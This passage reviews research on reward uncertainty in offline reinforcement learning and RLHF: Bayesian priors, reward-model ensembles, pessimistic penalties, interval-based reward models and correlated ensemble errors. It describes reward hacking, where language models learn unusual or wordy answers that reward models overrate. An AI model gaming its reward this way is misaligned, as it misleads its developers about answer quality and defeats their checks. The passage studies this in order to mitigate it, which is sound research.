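Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge an offline policy by both its initial performance and how well it can improve after training. They want policies that can remember what has happened, try uncertain actions, and correct mistakes. A conservative method may give a promising but unfamiliar action almost no probability, which may make the action hard to recover in later training.

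In their Bayesian version, the posterior from the records becomes the prior for what the agent sees next:

P(M | D, h) ∝ P(M | D) · P(h | M, D),

where h is what has happened since the agent started acting. The agent tries an uncertain action when the value of information exceeds the expected cost, so the usual tests may undervalue the approach. An agent that spends one episode exploring looks worse than a cautious one in that episode, but may do better over the next ten. The paper therefore proposes scoring agents on their total reward over several episodes in the same environment.

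That proposal suits a robot that can fail and try again. The paper accepts that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that conservatism fits the need for safety in high-stakes settings. It also leaves open where the prior should come from. One suggestion is to use a large model trained on broad data about how the world behaves. The choice of training data would then determine much of the prior. The paper argues for a research direction and reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show that such a prior would remove the need for the settings that NEUBAY's designers tuned.

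### Uncertain rewards for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with rewards. They collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict these judgements, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may be accurate for answers like those that people compared, but the language model can learn to write unusual answers that the reward model scores far too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers usually limit it with the KL penalty mentioned earlier, whose weight is β.

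Many researchers add a penalty for uncertainty about the reward. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to measure this uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and take the variance of their scores. Another way is to put a normal prior on a single reward model's parameters and approximate the posterior.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that conservative ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models were highly effective against reward hacking. One takes the lowest score, and another takes the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead. The designer has to choose the multiple for both the variance and the standard deviation.

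*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) used an approximate posterior to choose the best of several answers. With an ordinary reward model, choosing from more answers eventually gave worse results, as judged by a more reliable reward model. Subtracting a penalty for posterior uncertainty helped considerably, but the posterior was not useful in this test without that penalty.

Averaging over a posterior without a penalty can leave training unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a normal posterior over the weights in a reward model's last layer. Because the reward is linear in these weights, averaging over them gives the same training update as using the single best estimate. The driver could benefit from uncertainty by learning on the way, but a language model in ordinary training gets no new evidence about what people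 want while it writes an answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that another Bayesian calculation makes the language model bolder. They assume that an answer with reward r is "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and average this probability over the posterior. If the posterior for the reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the answer gets an effective reward of

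μ + σ²/(2β).

Their pessimistic alternative applies Hansen and Sargent's rule to the reward, with β as the opponent's cost, which gives

μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose β is 0.5. A familiar answer has a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unusual answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Familiar answer | Unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.80 | 1 |
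| Averaging exp(r/β) | 0.81 | 2 |
| Pessimistic | 0.79 | 0 |

The posterior is the same in each row. Averaging exp(r/β) rewards uncertainty because the function curves upwards, like a risk-seeker's utility function. Whether the language model is bold, neutral or cautious therefore depends on the curvature its designer chooses.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic rule and note that it has no separate penalty weight, since 1/(2β) takes the place of λ, but someone still has to choose β. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β to limit changes to the language model and to guard against a wrong reward, though they acknowledge that these are distinct purposes and may need different values. They did not test the rule in experiments.

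Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead have the reward model predict a range for each score and give answers with wide ranges, which indicate uncertainty, less influence on training. The usual method compares each answer's score with the average for its group. In one of the paper's examples, a group of four answers averages 9 points, with a good answer scoring 8 and a wordy, repetitive one scoring 20. The usual method therefore discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one.

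They calculate how much to reduce it from the widths of the ranges and the variation in scores. In their experiments on three datasets, this method led to less reward hacking and better answers than standard training. The designer still chooses how often the ranges should contain the true reward. The guarantee that they do so assumes that new answers resemble the held-out examples used to adjust the ranges. This becomes less likely as the language model learns to write differently.

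Uncertainty is easier to use without a penalty when developers can ask people for more judgements. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration while collecting comparisons. The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard offline training on 200,000. The value of information predicts this behaviour, although part of the gain came from other changes to the training method.

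Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, identify a problem that no penalty on disagreement can solve. If every reward model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, they don't disagree about it. Suppose there are J models, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error in the ensemble's average then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

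while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores within the ensemble, is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

provided that the models have no fixed differences in how generously they score a given prompt.

If five models each have an error variance of σ² = 1 and their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error variance of the average rises to 0.84 and the disagreement falls to 0.16. The ensemble then looks five times as certain, even though its average is much less reliable. Adding models doesn't help much, because at this correlation the error variance cannot fall below 0.8.

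Choosing the best-scoring answer from many makes this worse, because it tends to select answers that the ensemble overrates. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest error among K independent answers grows roughly in proportion to √(log K). Increasing λ doesn't correct an error that all the models share, because λ multiplies their disagreement, which is zero.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect such shared errors from the models' scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if people really preferred long answers that much. The developer needs outside evidence about quality. A single stronger reward model is not enough, because its own random errors look like errors the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks with independent errors, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate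 reward model.
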